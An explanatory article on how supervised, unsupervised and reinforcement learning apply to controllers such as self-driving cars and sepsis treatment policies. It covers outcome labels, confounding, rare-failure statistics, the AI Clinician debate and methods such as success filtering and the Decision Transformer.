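# Supervised and unsupervised learning, and whether autonomous control needs specified goals

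## Labels, goals and feedback in a controller that learns

Supervised and unsupervised learning are two ways of fitting a computer model to data. In supervised learning, each example comes with the output the model should produce. A photograph may come with the name of the animal it shows, for instance, or a house with its sale price. In unsupervised learning, the examples come without these outputs, and the model can only find patterns among them, such as which photographs resemble one another or which houses form a group.

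The terms "supervised" and "unsupervised" become ambiguous when the model has to act. A program that steers a car, holds an aircraft at its altitude or sets the dose of a drug serves a purpose, which its makers have to build into it. They can write the purpose down, or they can record people doing the job and train the program on the recordings. For driving, training on recordings is now the usual first step. *TerraTransfer* (2026), a paper on self-driving systems, puts the camera logs needed for training at production scale at hundreds of thousands of hours. Some engineers expect that with enough recordings nobody will need to write the purpose down, while others doubt that any amount of footage contains it. Judging between these views requires knowing what a recording contains. The two terms are little help with this, because engineers call training on the same driving logs "supervised"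 in one place and "unsupervised" in another.

### The control loop

A controller works in a loop. Sensors deliver an observation, the controller picks an action, the action changes the situation, and the sensors deliver a new observation. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, a tutorial for engineers, write this as a short set of equations. Slightly simplified, they come to

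$$a_k = \pi(o_k), \qquad s_{k+1} = f(s_k, a_k, w_k).$$

Here $k$ counts time steps and $s_k$ is the state, meaning the position and speed of the car and of everything near it. The observation $o_k$ is what the sensors pick up of that state, $a_k$ is the action, and $w_k$ is a disturbance such as a gust of wind or a patch of ice. The function $f$ represents the physics and the behaviour of other road users. The controller $\pi$, which many papers call the policy, is the written or learned rule that turns observations into actions. In a simple cruise control, $\pi$ is a line or two of arithmetic. In an end-to-end system, $\pi$ is a neural network that engineers train as a whole, from sensor input to driving decision, with no hand-written steps between. The network's behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written $\theta$.

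A system runs in closed loop when its own actions change what it observes next. For example, a controller that brakes half a second late at a junction changes the scene it has to act on next. Replaying a recorded drive to a controller is not closed loop, because the recorded car brakes where the human driver braked, whatever the controller would have done.

To compare controllers, Schoellig and colleagues add an objective $J$, a number that encodes the task (follow this path, use little energy) and is smaller for better controllers. They also add constraints on the system's states and actions. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) set up the problem the same way in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, with a model of how the robot moves, a cost function that defines its task, and constraints that define the safe states, such as the lane a self-driving car must stay in. A goal specification is an explicit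 statement of what the controller should achieve or avoid. It can be a cost, a constraint, a logical formula or a target state.

In both papers, any of these components may be unknown at the start, and data can then help. This is routine for the robot's motion. If engineers do not know how a loaded truck brakes on a wet slope, they measure it. An unknown cost function is stranger, because it describes what somebody wants from the truck, and it is not obvious which measurements of the truck would reveal that.

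### Training loss and goal

To train a model is to adjust $\theta$ in small steps so that some number computed from data goes down. That number is the training loss. It need not be the thing the designer cares about, and in machine learning it usually is not. *How Learning Differs from Pure Optimization*, a section of the textbook *Deep Learning* by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, describes the arrangement frankly: people care about a performance measure $P$, and they reduce a different quantity $J$ in the hope that $P$ will improve. (The letter is a trap for anyone who reads both literatures. Control engineers write $J$ for the goal, and the textbook writes $J$ for its stand-in.)

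A network with a lower training loss can be the more dangerous driver, as an invented example shows. Suppose a network learns to reproduce how hard human drivers brake, measured in metres per second squared. The training loss is the average squared difference between its braking and theirs over 10,000 recorded moments. Network A is off by 0.1 at every moment, so its loss is 0.01. Network B matches the driver exactly at 9,999 moments but does not brake at the remaining one, where the driver braked at 8 because a child ran into the road. B's loss is 64 divided by 10,000, or 0.0064, which is lower than A's even though B failed to brake for the child.

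An engineer can compute B's loss from the recording, but finding out how B drives requires letting it drive, on a road or in a simulator. Some methods skip the stand-in loss and optimize the goal directly. In one example from Schoellig and colleagues, a program tunes a single number in a controller that balances a pole on a cart. It tries a value, runs the system for 30 seconds, and averages a penalty for straying from the target and for using force. That average is the goal measure itself, and the search settles on a near-optimal value after five rounds. This is practical when a bad try only makes a pole fall over. It suits cars poorly, because they have millions of parameters to set and share the road with other people, which is a large part of the appeal of training on recordings.

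### Four kinds of learning

The data for supervised learning are pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, an input and the output to reproduce. Writing $h_\theta$ for the model and $\ell$ for a measure of how far its answer lies from the given one, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(h_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big).$$

*Goodfellow Deep Learning* (Ma, 2025), a set of notes on the same textbook section, gives this average over the data set as the general form of what machine learning minimises. Imitation learning, in which a controller learns to reproduce demonstrated actions, fits this form directly. In its simplest version, behaviour cloning, the input is the situation and the output is what the expert did there. The expert can be a machine. Schoellig and colleagues describe engineers who run a slow planning algorithm offline, store its decisions, and train a fast network to reproduce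 them.

Unsupervised learning starts from the inputs $x_i$ alone. A standard example is clustering, and the best-known method of clustering places $m$ centres $c_1, \dots, c_m$ so that every example lies close to one of them:

$$\min_{c_1,\dots,c_m} \; \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{j} \,\lVert x_i - c_j \rVert^2.$$

An unsupervised learner given recordings of cars at a junction might separate those that turned from those that went straight. It would not name the groups or rank them from best to worst.

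In self-supervised learning the target comes from the recording itself. The trainer hides a part of the data, commonly the next part, and the model has to predict it. For a recording of observations and actions the objective can read

$$\min_\theta \; -\sum_{k} \log p_\theta\big(o_{k+1} \mid o_1,\dots,o_k,\; a_1,\dots,a_k\big),$$

where $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave to what actually came next. The loss is small when the real continuation rarely surprises the model. A model of this sort, which predicts the next observation from the current situation and an action, is a world model. One from the British company Wayve, which Hu, Russell and colleagues (2023), in *GAIA-1*, presented, turns driving video, text and actions into a sequence of discrete symbols and learns to predict the next symbol, as a language model predicts the next word. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical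 AI* (2026) gives its training loss as a sum of this logarithmic kind. Hu and colleagues themselves call the task "unsupervised sequence modeling", so even here the older word survives beside the newer one.

Reinforcement learning needs a number called the reward, $r$, for each step. The controller acts, receives rewards, and changes so as to collect more of them in total:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r(s_k, a_k)\right].$$

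The symbol $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over possible outcomes under $\pi$, and $\gamma$, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Brunke and colleagues point out that reward is negative cost, so this is the control engineer's $J$ with the opposite sign. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate it with the cart and pole, this time with the pole hanging down at the start. The controller can push left, push right or do nothing. Its reward is a product of three factors, which are largest when the pole is upright, when the cart is at the centre of its track, and when the pole has stopped swinging. When the pole hangs straight down, the reward is zero. Nobody shows the controller the right push. It tries pushes, some of them at random, and over many attempts finds those that lead to high reward. Reinforcement learning can also work from a fixed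 set of old recordings, without new trials, if the recordings include the rewards.

### What a recording can carry

Those four names describe how a training problem is set up. For a controller, the information the data contain about good and bad behaviour matters more, and the names don't specify it. A control recording contains a few types of item.

An action label is a record of what a person or an expert system did in a situation, which the controller learns to reproduce as its output. For example, the brake pressure recorded at each tenth of a second is an action label, but it doesn't show whether braking was wise.

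The next kind of information is what happened afterwards, such as the following video frame, the new speed or the patient's next blood pressure reading. Every recording that runs over time includes this without extra labelling. It takes the same form for a crash as for a safe stop, and a world model trained on both learns to predict both.

An outcome label records how well an episode or an action turned out, such as success, failure or a score, according to a criterion that somebody chose. Recordings of machines do not include outcome labels by default. Schoellig and colleagues describe the usual recorded data as inputs, states and sensor outputs. Brunke and colleagues define a data set with two further entries for every sample, the cost incurred and the value of the safety constraints, and only these two entries reflect a judgement of how well the system did. Hospital records contain more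 outcome information than driving logs, since a chart that lists the doses commonly ends with a discharge or a death.

A preference, in which a person picks the better of two results, gives less information than a score. *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2023) describes how chatbot developers use preferences. The network first learns to predict the next word across trillions of words of internet text. People then rank its answers to given questions, and further training shifts it towards the answers they ranked higher. A ranking only compares results, so one of two dangerous lane changes will still rank above the other.

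Driving companies also spend heavily on another kind of label, which marks what is in the scene, such as a lorry or the edge of a lane. A log can have every lorry labelled and still not record whether the driver overtook safely. Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) write in *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* that supervision lets a system distinguish behaviour it should learn from behaviour it should avoid, and that raw sensor data lack this grounding until they are annotated. But the manual annotations they go on to describe capture objects, trajectories and cues about how road users interact.

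### Why the same driving logs get both names

The usual vocabulary fails for imitation of human drivers. In form, imitation is supervised learning, since it uses the formula for pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of an input and an output to match. Schoellig and colleagues call it a supervised learning problem without further comment. *DriveZero* (2026), a paper on training cars without human demonstrations, describes the recorded human trajectory as "the sole source of supervision" in imitation.

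Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the chief executive and chief technology officer of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, use the word "unsupervised" instead. Their slides for the talk *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility* attribute to the end-to-end approach the premise that "unsupervised data alone" can make a car reliable enough. The next slides write the objective of that approach as maximising $P(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is the video so far and $y$ is the path that a human would take next. This is a supervised objective, with $y$ as the action label. Mobileye's own account of the talk explains the choice of word, stressing that millions of cars send in driving data that no person has to label or interpret. The two men worry that this objective gives more weight to a common but incorrect manoeuvre than to a rare and correct one.

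A second company, Imagry, which sells driving software, draws the line between supervised and unsupervised learning in yet another place. In *Supervised vs. Unsupervised Learning in AI-based Autonomous Driving Solutions*, its chief technology officer, Shaviv, calls Tesla's training on data from its customers' cars "unsupervised" and Imagry's own method "supervised". Yet by his description, Imagry's networks also learn by imitating the paths that human drivers took. Imagry adds annotations that follow a fixed policy, and its staff filter out undesirable behaviour before training begins. Keeping some recordings and discarding others is a way of grading them, so "supervision" in his sense is a crude outcome label. Shaviv's page is marketing, and both companies are describing a competitor, so neither account is good evidence of what Tesla does, though both are adequate evidence of how engineers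 use the words.

Each of these usages refers to something real, but they conflict because each speaker means a different kind of missing label. Raw driving logs have action labels but lack outcome labels and usually scene labels too. Specifying the kind of label resolves the disagreement over the word. "Unlabelled data" is safe to use only for recordings to which nobody has added a judgement, and only if the speaker says which kind of label is missing.

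Imitation could equally be classed as self-supervised learning, because the human driver's path over the next few seconds is also the next part of the recording. The same recorded path is an action label if the network's output controls the steering and brakes, and a prediction target if another component uses the output as a forecast. One system can also go through several kinds of training. According to *TerraTransfer*, the standard recipe begins with large-scale imitation of logged human driving and continues with fine-tuning, which may mean more imitation on selected demonstrations, reinforcement learning against expert trajectories, or reinforcement learning in a simulator. Each stage of this training has a definite type, but the resulting car as a whole is neither a supervised nor an unsupervised learner.

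*The illusion of unsupervised learning*, an essay on machine learning in general, argues for dropping the distinction and counting anything that steers a model in a particular direction as supervision. Somebody has to choose the features by which a clustering method compares its examples, and the essay suggests that this choice should count as much as a human annotator's. It treats next-word prediction as plainly supervised, because the text contains the answer. The point about choices is correct and applies to controllers, since whoever chooses the drivers and the city a car learns from shapes what the car will do. But the proposed definition is too broad. If everything is supervision, the word no longer distinguishes a log in which somebody marked the near misses from one in which nobody did, and a safety engineer needs to know which kind the car learned from.

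The words "Supervised" and "Unsupervised" in the names of Tesla's driving products refer to whether a human has to watch the road, not to supervised or unsupervised learning.

### A thousand approaches to a stop sign

To illustrate the classification, suppose a fleet of cars records 1,000 approaches to the same stop sign, where the law requires a full stop. In 900 of them, the driver slows down and rolls across the line at walking pace. In the other 100, the driver stops completely before moving off. None ends in a collision. Each recording contains the camera video, the car's speed, and the positions of the pedals and steering wheel, from well before the line until the car has cleared the junction.

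| Signal | What the 1,000 recordings hold |
|---|---|
| What was done | Pedals and steering at every moment, in 900 rolls and 100 full stops |
| What happened next | A following frame and speed for every moment but the last |
| How it turned out | No collision, 1,000 times; no mark for obeying or disobeying the sign |
| Which of two results a person prefers | Nothing |

For the outcome row, one could label each recording "no collision", but that label is the same for every recording, so no training method can use it to tell a roll from a stop. The speed trace does distinguish them. A program with the rule "success means that the speed reached zero before the line" would mark 100 successes and 900 failures without a human watching any of the videos. The recordings contain all the numbers the program needs, but they don't contain the rule for what counts as success.

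The other kinds of training also need people to supply something the recordings lack. Clustering by speed would probably find two groups, one nine times the size of the other, but an engineer would have to decide what the sizes mean. Preference training would need people to compare approaches. There are 90,000 ways to pair a roll with a stop, and a traffic officer and a passenger late for work might disagree about most of them. Reinforcement learning needs someone to supply a reward. If the reward only punishes collisions, all 1,000 approaches score the same. Without any change to the recordings, adding a small penalty for every second of delay ranks the rolls higher because they are quicker, while adding a large enough penalty for crossing the line while still moving ranks the stops higher.

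A tutorial by Schoellig and colleagues includes a table of what each family of methods requires before learning can begin. Reinforcement learning requires a reward function and a definition of the states and actions, while imitation learning requires an expert. The reward function and the expert both come from outside the learning method, and they determine what the finished controller will try to do. In the stop sign example, the expert is a crowd of drivers, nine in ten of whom broke the law.

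## What it means for data to record success or failure

### The criterion behind a label

An outcome label depends on someone's criterion for success. All 1,000 approaches to the stop sign succeed if success means no collision, but only 100 do if it means a full stop.

Drivers disagree about stop signs, and crash counts suggest that deciding which crashes are failures also requires a rule. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, noted that Google's self-driving cars had been in 11 crashes over about 1.3 million miles. Seven of these were too minor to require a report to the Department of Motor Vehicles, two involved an injury, and none killed anyone. The same driving therefore contains 11, 4, 2 or no failures, depending on whether one counts all crashes, reportable crashes, crashes with injuries or fatal crashes.

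Even to record whether a patient died, a hospital researcher has to choose a deadline. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues report three death rates for the same 17,083 intensive-care admissions in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They found that 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died before leaving hospital, and 18.9% died within 90 days. A patient who went home and died there six weeks after admission counts as a success by the first two measures and a failure by the third.

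Treating whatever is unusual as a failure would be one way to get the rule from the data alone, but at the stop sign it would count the 100 drivers who obeyed the law as failures.

### How judgements enter the data

The simplest outcome label is a yes-or-no flag, such as a crash report or a death certificate. Flags treat all failures alike, so a scraped bumper can count as much as a broken leg. A score makes finer distinctions. Intensive-care doctors use one called SOFA, which adds up points for how badly each of several organ systems is failing. Its designers had to decide how many points a failing kidney should get compared with low blood pressure, and every label computed from the score depends on that decision.

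In road tests of self-driving cars, a trained operator sits behind the wheel and takes control when something seems about to go wrong. This takeover often serves as the label for failure. Kalra and Paddock describe how developers then work out what the car would have done without the intervention, and whether it would have crashed. The takeover only records that the operator expected trouble, so the data will include failures that would never have happened if the operator is nervous, and will miss close calls if the operator is inattentive.

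Selection is harder to notice. Suppose an engineer deletes the 900 rolls at the stop sign and keeps the 100 full stops. None of the remaining files is marked, yet a network that imitates them will learn to stop. The engineer's judgement is implicit in the choice of which files to delete, so a colleague who receives only the 100 files can't see it. Companies that pick clips for training, as Tesla does from its customers' cars, add judgement to their data in this way. However, a network that has never seen a roll can't learn from the data what to do after crossing the line too fast.

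Data selection that looks like routine cleaning can depend on a judgment about what people were trying to do. Komorowski and colleagues used hospital records but excluded patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment, since those doctors were no longer trying to keep the patient alive. The records did not directly state that treatment had been withdrawn, so the researchers inferred it from a pattern of late death and stopped medication. The exclusion is sensible, but it means the researchers applied their view of the doctors' aims before any training began.

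### Luck and delay

A bad action can have a good outcome by luck. Suppose that rolling through the stop sign causes a collision once in 100,000 passes. The chance of no collisions in 900 rolls is about 99%, so labels based on collisions will almost certainly mark every roll as a success. In medicine, some patients die after the best available care and others recover after poor care. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), a study of how clinicians respond to treatment advice from AI, says that decisions about fluids and drugs in sepsis strongly affect outcomes on average, but that their influence on an individual outcome is "largely unknowable". Averaging over many similar cases reduces the effect of luck, but this requires having enough cases and deciding which are similar enough.

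A delayed outcome makes it hard to tell which action caused it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis as an example. A sepsis patient's record can contain up to 20 treatment decisions, one every four hours, and a single outcome at the end. If the patient dies, the label is the same whether all 20 decisions were poor or 19 were sound and one was fatal. The cause is easier to identify in diabetes, because glucose readings can show the effect of each decision soon after a doctor makes it.

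For sepsis, one could similarly grade each decision by the patient's next blood pressure reading. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) warns against this, citing trials in which treatments aimed at blood pressure, urine output or oxygen levels led to worse long-term survival. A label recorded soon after an action is easier to trace to that action, but it may reward treatments that make patients less likely to survive.

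### The outcome of the action nobody took

A recording shows what happened after the action taken, but not what would have happened after the alternatives. When Gottesman and colleagues applied a standard reinforcement learning method to sepsis records, it tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died anyway. Because the records had no examples of very sick patients left untreated, the method rated no treatment above the treatments with poor recorded outcomes.

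A related problem, confounding, arises when the reason for an action also affects the outcome. The invented figures below describe a drug that reduces deaths among both severe and mild cases.

| Patients | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| 200 severe cases | 90 of 180 died (50%) | 12 of 20 died (60%) |
| 800 mild cases | 5 of 100 died (5%) | 42 of 700 died (6%) |
| All 1,000 | 95 of 280 died (34%) | 54 of 720 died (7.5%) |

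In the bottom row the drug looks more than four times as deadly as no treatment, because doctors gave it mostly to people who were already likely to die. An analyst who knows how ill each patient was can correct for this. If the doctor judged severity from something that nobody wrote down, such as the patient's colour, the analyst cannot recover it from the records.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment by Oberst and Sontag that shows the effect under controlled conditions. They used a sepsis simulator, which let them go back and try a different treatment, and hid the patients' glucose level and diabetes status from the learning method. The learned policy looked good when judged from the logged data but performed poorly when the researchers ran it in the simulator.

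### When failures are rare

Sometimes the data contain no failures at all. Suppose a system completes $n$ independent trials without one. If its true failure probability is $p$, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. For the 1,000 collision-free approaches to the stop sign, it means the clean record is compatible with a collision rate of almost 3 in 1,000. The rule assumes that the approaches are independent. If a few dozen commuters made most of them, the record is weaker evidence about drivers in general.

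Kalra and Paddock apply the same formula to road deaths. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) estimates a similar rate for 2025, 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, which lowers the requirement to about 272 million miles.

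Those figures assume perfect driving during the test. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires observing about $(1.96/0.2)^2 \approx 96$ deaths, which takes 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. If the cars really are 20% safer than people, an 80% chance of demonstrating it takes more than 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the fleet of 100. A fleet of 10,000 cars could cover the distance in about five years, but its software would change many times in that period, making it unclear how many of the old miles still counted.

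Counting crashes instead of deaths makes the problem much easier. Human drivers have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, and 1.6 million crash-free miles are enough to match that benchmark. The same 100 cars could drive that far in a month. Engineers get usable numbers years sooner this way, but they then need some reason to believe that a car with few crashes will also cause few deaths.

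Kalra and Paddock were writing about testing, but the same arithmetic applies to training data. A log of 275 million miles of ordinary human driving contains about three deaths, so a controller trained on it has about three examples of failure if the outcome label is "somebody died".

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail*, argue that rarity also slows learning from action labels, and by more than the rule of three implies. They run Mobileye, which has a commercial interest in the limits of end-to-end learning, and the article ends by pointing readers to the company's own remedy.

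Their argument starts from common scenes in which several actions are correct. If half of all drivers pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, each recording still shows only one choice. Networks usually learn by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters after each example or small batch. Even when a network already has the probabilities right, every new example pushes it a little to the left or the right. These pushes average out to zero, but over $T$ examples they add up like a random walk, whose typical size grows with $\sqrt{T}$. A rare scene with probability $p$ pushes consistently in one direction, but it turns up only about $pT$ times. In a network with $d$ inputs, about $1/\sqrt{d}$ of each random push falls in the direction that matters for the rare scene. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

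$$\text{SnR} \approx \frac{pT}{\sqrt{T/d}} = p\sqrt{Td}, \qquad\text{so learning the scene needs}\qquad T \gtrsim \frac{1}{d\,p^2}.$$

By this estimate, a scene ten times rarer needs a hundred times as much data, while under the rule of three it needs only ten times as much. The two men then consider data with a long tail of ever rarer scenes. For a moderate tail, the error shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times the data. For a heavier tail, it shrinks as $T^{-0.1}$, and halving it takes about 1,000 times the data.

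The derivation covers a network with a single hidden layer and artificial data built to show the problem. The claim that deep networks do even worse is a conjecture, and the article offers no experiment to test it. The article also calls the limits "information-theoretic", which is a stronger claim than the mathematics supports. Each rare scene in the construction has one correct answer, so a program that stored examples in a table could return that answer after a single example. The difficulty comes from the training method, and engineers can change the method or show the network rare scenes more often. If they show rare scenes more often, they again have to select which ones are worth showing.

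### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to train a treatment policy on recorded outcomes is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues presented in 2018. It recommends treatment for sepsis, a severe infection that causes life-threatening organ damage. Doctors give these patients intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels, but they disagree about the right amounts.

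The researchers took the 17,083 admissions from a Boston hospital and divided up to 72 hours of each patient's record into four-hour steps. They clustered the patients' conditions into 750 states using 48 variables, such as vital signs and laboratory results. Five dose levels for each treatment gave 25 possible actions. The reward was +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not. They counted how often each action led from one state to another, leaving out any transition that occurred fewer than five times. They computed the policy with the highest expected reward, built 500 versions of the model, and kept the one with the best guaranteed performance on held-out patients.

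They tested this version on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive-care units. Those records did not include survival at 90 days, so the team used death in hospital as the label instead. On the scale from −100 to +100, they estimated the median value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and that of the AI policy at 84.5. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors gave the doses that the AI Clinician would have recommended. Its policy would have given patients less fluid than the doctors did, and vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%.

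Ignoring the small discount on later rewards, a value of 56.9 corresponds to about 22 deaths per 100 patients and 84.5 to about 8. The paper notes that attempts over the previous 10 to 15 years to develop new sepsis treatments had all failed to reduce mortality. A fall of almost two thirds from changing the doses of two familiar treatments is large enough to cast doubt on the estimate.

No patient received treatment from the AI policy, so the 84.5 comes from reweighting old records. Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, explain the basic method. Each patient's result $R_n$ gets a weight $w_n$, which depends on how likely the recorded treatments $a_t$ in states $s_t$ were under the new policy and under the doctors' own:

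$$\hat V = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} w_n R_n, \qquad w_n = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

The estimate gives heavy weight to histories in which the doctors did what the new policy would have done, and almost none to the rest. If doctors choose the recommended action half the time, independently at each step, about one history in 8,000 will match the policy throughout 13 steps, the average length in Gottesman and colleagues' data. That leaves about two of 17,083 admissions. The AI Clinician's developers softened the policy so that partial matches also counted a little, and rescaled the weights, but a small share of the patients can still dominate the estimate.

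Gottesman and colleagues tried several versions of this method on a learned sepsis policy of their own. In one version, the policy was estimated to do better than the doctors, but another, which relied less on a model of the patients, showed no clear advantage. The team also repeated the clustering with 100 states and different random starting points, and the resulting policies agreed with the original on only 26% of treatment choices.

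Jeter and colleagues published a critique in 2019, *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. According to the developers' reply, the critique found that a policy of giving no drugs at all scored higher than the doctors in most runs. The developers explain that the method can judge such a policy only on patients who received no drugs, and those are the healthiest. They add that the AI Clinician recommends more vasopressor than doctors give, so the same bias cannot account for its score. Their account of this bias is convincing, but they also concede that the method can rank withholding all drugs above real care, which makes a high score from it weak evidence for any policy.

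The two sides also disagreed about the label. The critics wanted more attention to short-term goals such as keeping blood pressure up, while the developers defended survival at 90 days as "what matters to patients". On safety, the developers pointed out that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time, so in the other 237 the policy recommends an action that doctors chose at most 5% of the time. In their reply, the developers agreed that the system is "nowhere near ready" to direct treatment and called for tests on current patients.

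Later work has mostly continued to use old patient records. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* showed doctors the AI Clinician's advice, but in 24 written patient scenarios. *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still selects its patients by the 2018 definition and divides their treatment into 25 actions. *medR* (2026) works on how to design the reward and uses sepsis as one of three test cases, so the criterion is still unsettled eight years later. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier projects of this kind often used methods prone to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluation. Their study proposes a more careful procedure, but it is also a simulation on past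 patients.

The claims have become more modest in places. *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, discusses a 2025 study that used data from more than 14,000 patients to learn a policy for when to start one particular vasopressor. The study projected that following the policy would multiply the odds of death by 0.81. The guide also explains a measure of how much hidden confounding it would take to produce such a result, using 1.46 as its example. At that value, an unrecorded factor that made both the treatment and the outcome about one and a half times as likely could explain the whole effect, and differences in how ill intensive care patients are can easily be that large. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, from August 2026, reports higher expected returns for its steroid policy in 3,070 patients and in a separate group of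 372. It concludes only that the policy's choices are "associated with potential survival benefits", because it too relied entirely on the records of patients whom doctors had already treated.

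## Training a controller from outcome labels

The AI Clinician chose doses by estimating their value from recorded deaths and survivals. Once every episode has an outcome label, trainers can also have the controller imitate only the episodes that went well, or show it how each episode turned out and later ask it for a good result. They can also rewrite the goal of a failed episode so that the episode counts as a success. These methods treat habit and luck differently, as an invented example shows.

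Suppose a robot attempts a task in 1,000 episodes, choosing one of two actions in each. It takes action A in 900 episodes and succeeds in 720 of them, or 80%. It takes action B in the other 100 and succeeds every time. Its overall success rate is 82%. Assume that the robot faced similar situations whichever action it took, so confounding does not explain the difference in success rates.

### Copying the successes

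Success filtering means deleting the failed episodes and imitating the rest. Here 820 episodes remain, and the robot took A in 720 of them. A network that imitates them takes A with probability 0.72/0.82, or about 88%, compared with 90% for the robot. The network succeeds 82.4% of the time, up from the robot's 82%. If the network always outputs the most common action, it takes A every time and succeeds 80% of the time, which is worse than the robot.

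In general, filtering turns the recorded behaviour $\pi_{\text{data}}$ into

$$\pi_{\text{filtered}}(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{data}}(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(\text{success} \mid s, a)}{P(\text{success} \mid s)}.$$

An action's share changes only in proportion to its success rate, so a common action that usually works stays common. Engineers can run the filtered controller, record new outcomes and filter again. Each round multiplies the odds of A against B by 0.8. If the odds start at nine to one, B becomes more common than A only after ten rounds.

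Filtering does better when data are plentiful and success depends little on luck. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) tested it in *Decision Transformer* on simulated walking robots, ranking the recordings by episode score and imitating only the top part. For one robot with middling data, imitating the best quarter scored 80.9, on a scale where an expert scores 100, while imitating everything scored 77.3. They point out that finding the best cut-off requires running the resulting controllers, which is a problem if the controller drives a car. The benchmark's designers had supplied the score in advance, but an engineer working with fleet recordings can supply the criterion years after the drive by deciding which clips to keep.

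### Asking for a result

Chen and colleagues' main proposal keeps all the recordings, good and bad, and adds each one's outcome to the network's input. They use a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and write each recording as a sequence

$$\hat R_1, s_1, a_1,\; \hat R_2, s_2, a_2,\; \dots, \qquad \hat R_t = \sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{t'}.$$

The return-to-go $\hat R_t$ is the total reward from time $t$ to the end of the recorded episode. A program can compute it because the episode is over. The network learns by ordinary supervised training to predict each action from what precedes it, including the return-to-go. At run time nobody knows the future reward, so the user enters the total they want, such as 1 for success. After each action, the program subtracts the reward just received from this target.

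Chen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a route-finding problem. The training data are random walks on a small network of points, with no expert examples. Each step earns a reward of −1 until the walker reaches the goal. When given a starting point and the highest possible return from it as a target, the trained model produces shortest paths, because some of the random walks happened to take a short route from that point.

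The Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 on the expert scale across nine combinations of simulated robot and data set. Plain imitation averaged 46.4, and conservative Q-learning (CQL), then a leading method of offline reinforcement learning, averaged 63.9. Results on Atari games were less even. On a scale where a professional player scores 100, the Decision Transformer scored 267.5 at Breakout to CQL's 211.1, but only 15.4 at Qbert to CQL's 104.2.

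Conditioning on the outcome does not solve the A/B problem, because it selects lucky episodes along with skilful ones. When conditioned on success, a network that has learned the data perfectly reproduces the actions that preceded success, and 88% of those were A.

*Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026) notes that users generally set the initial target return above the theoretical maximum to push the network towards better episodes. No recorded episode has such a return, so the resulting behaviour depends on how the network extrapolates. *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (2026) describes the ideal as a family of controllers, one for each target. These controllers all share a criterion that the reward's designer fixes before training, and the user chooses only how much of it to request. If the recorded reward measures speed, for example, the user cannot request a gentle ride by changing the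 target.

### Estimating what an action is worth

Value estimation measures how well each action turns out, regardless of how often it is taken. In the example, A has a value of 0.8 and B has a value of 1.0. A controller that picks the action with the higher value always takes B and always succeeds. The method depends on the 180 failed episodes, because without them both actions would have a value of 1.0.

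When an episode has many steps, the value of an action includes what the controller can achieve afterwards. Reinforcement learning writes this as

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big],$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Offline reinforcement learning solves this equation on recorded data. Repeated updates carry the value of a good ending back to the actions that led there, even across recordings.

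Suppose one recording shows a car approaching a parking bay at a perfect angle and then clipping the kerb. In another, the driver shuffles back and forth, reaches the same position at the mouth of the bay, and parks. The second recording shows that this position is good, so the approach in the first also gets a high value. The learned controller can then combine the clean approach with the successful finish, which engineers call stitching. Success filtering would discard the clean approach and copy the shuffling. A Decision Transformer has a similar problem, because the clean approach appears in its data with a failing return. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists difficulty with stitching as the method's central limitation and covers later variants that try to add it.

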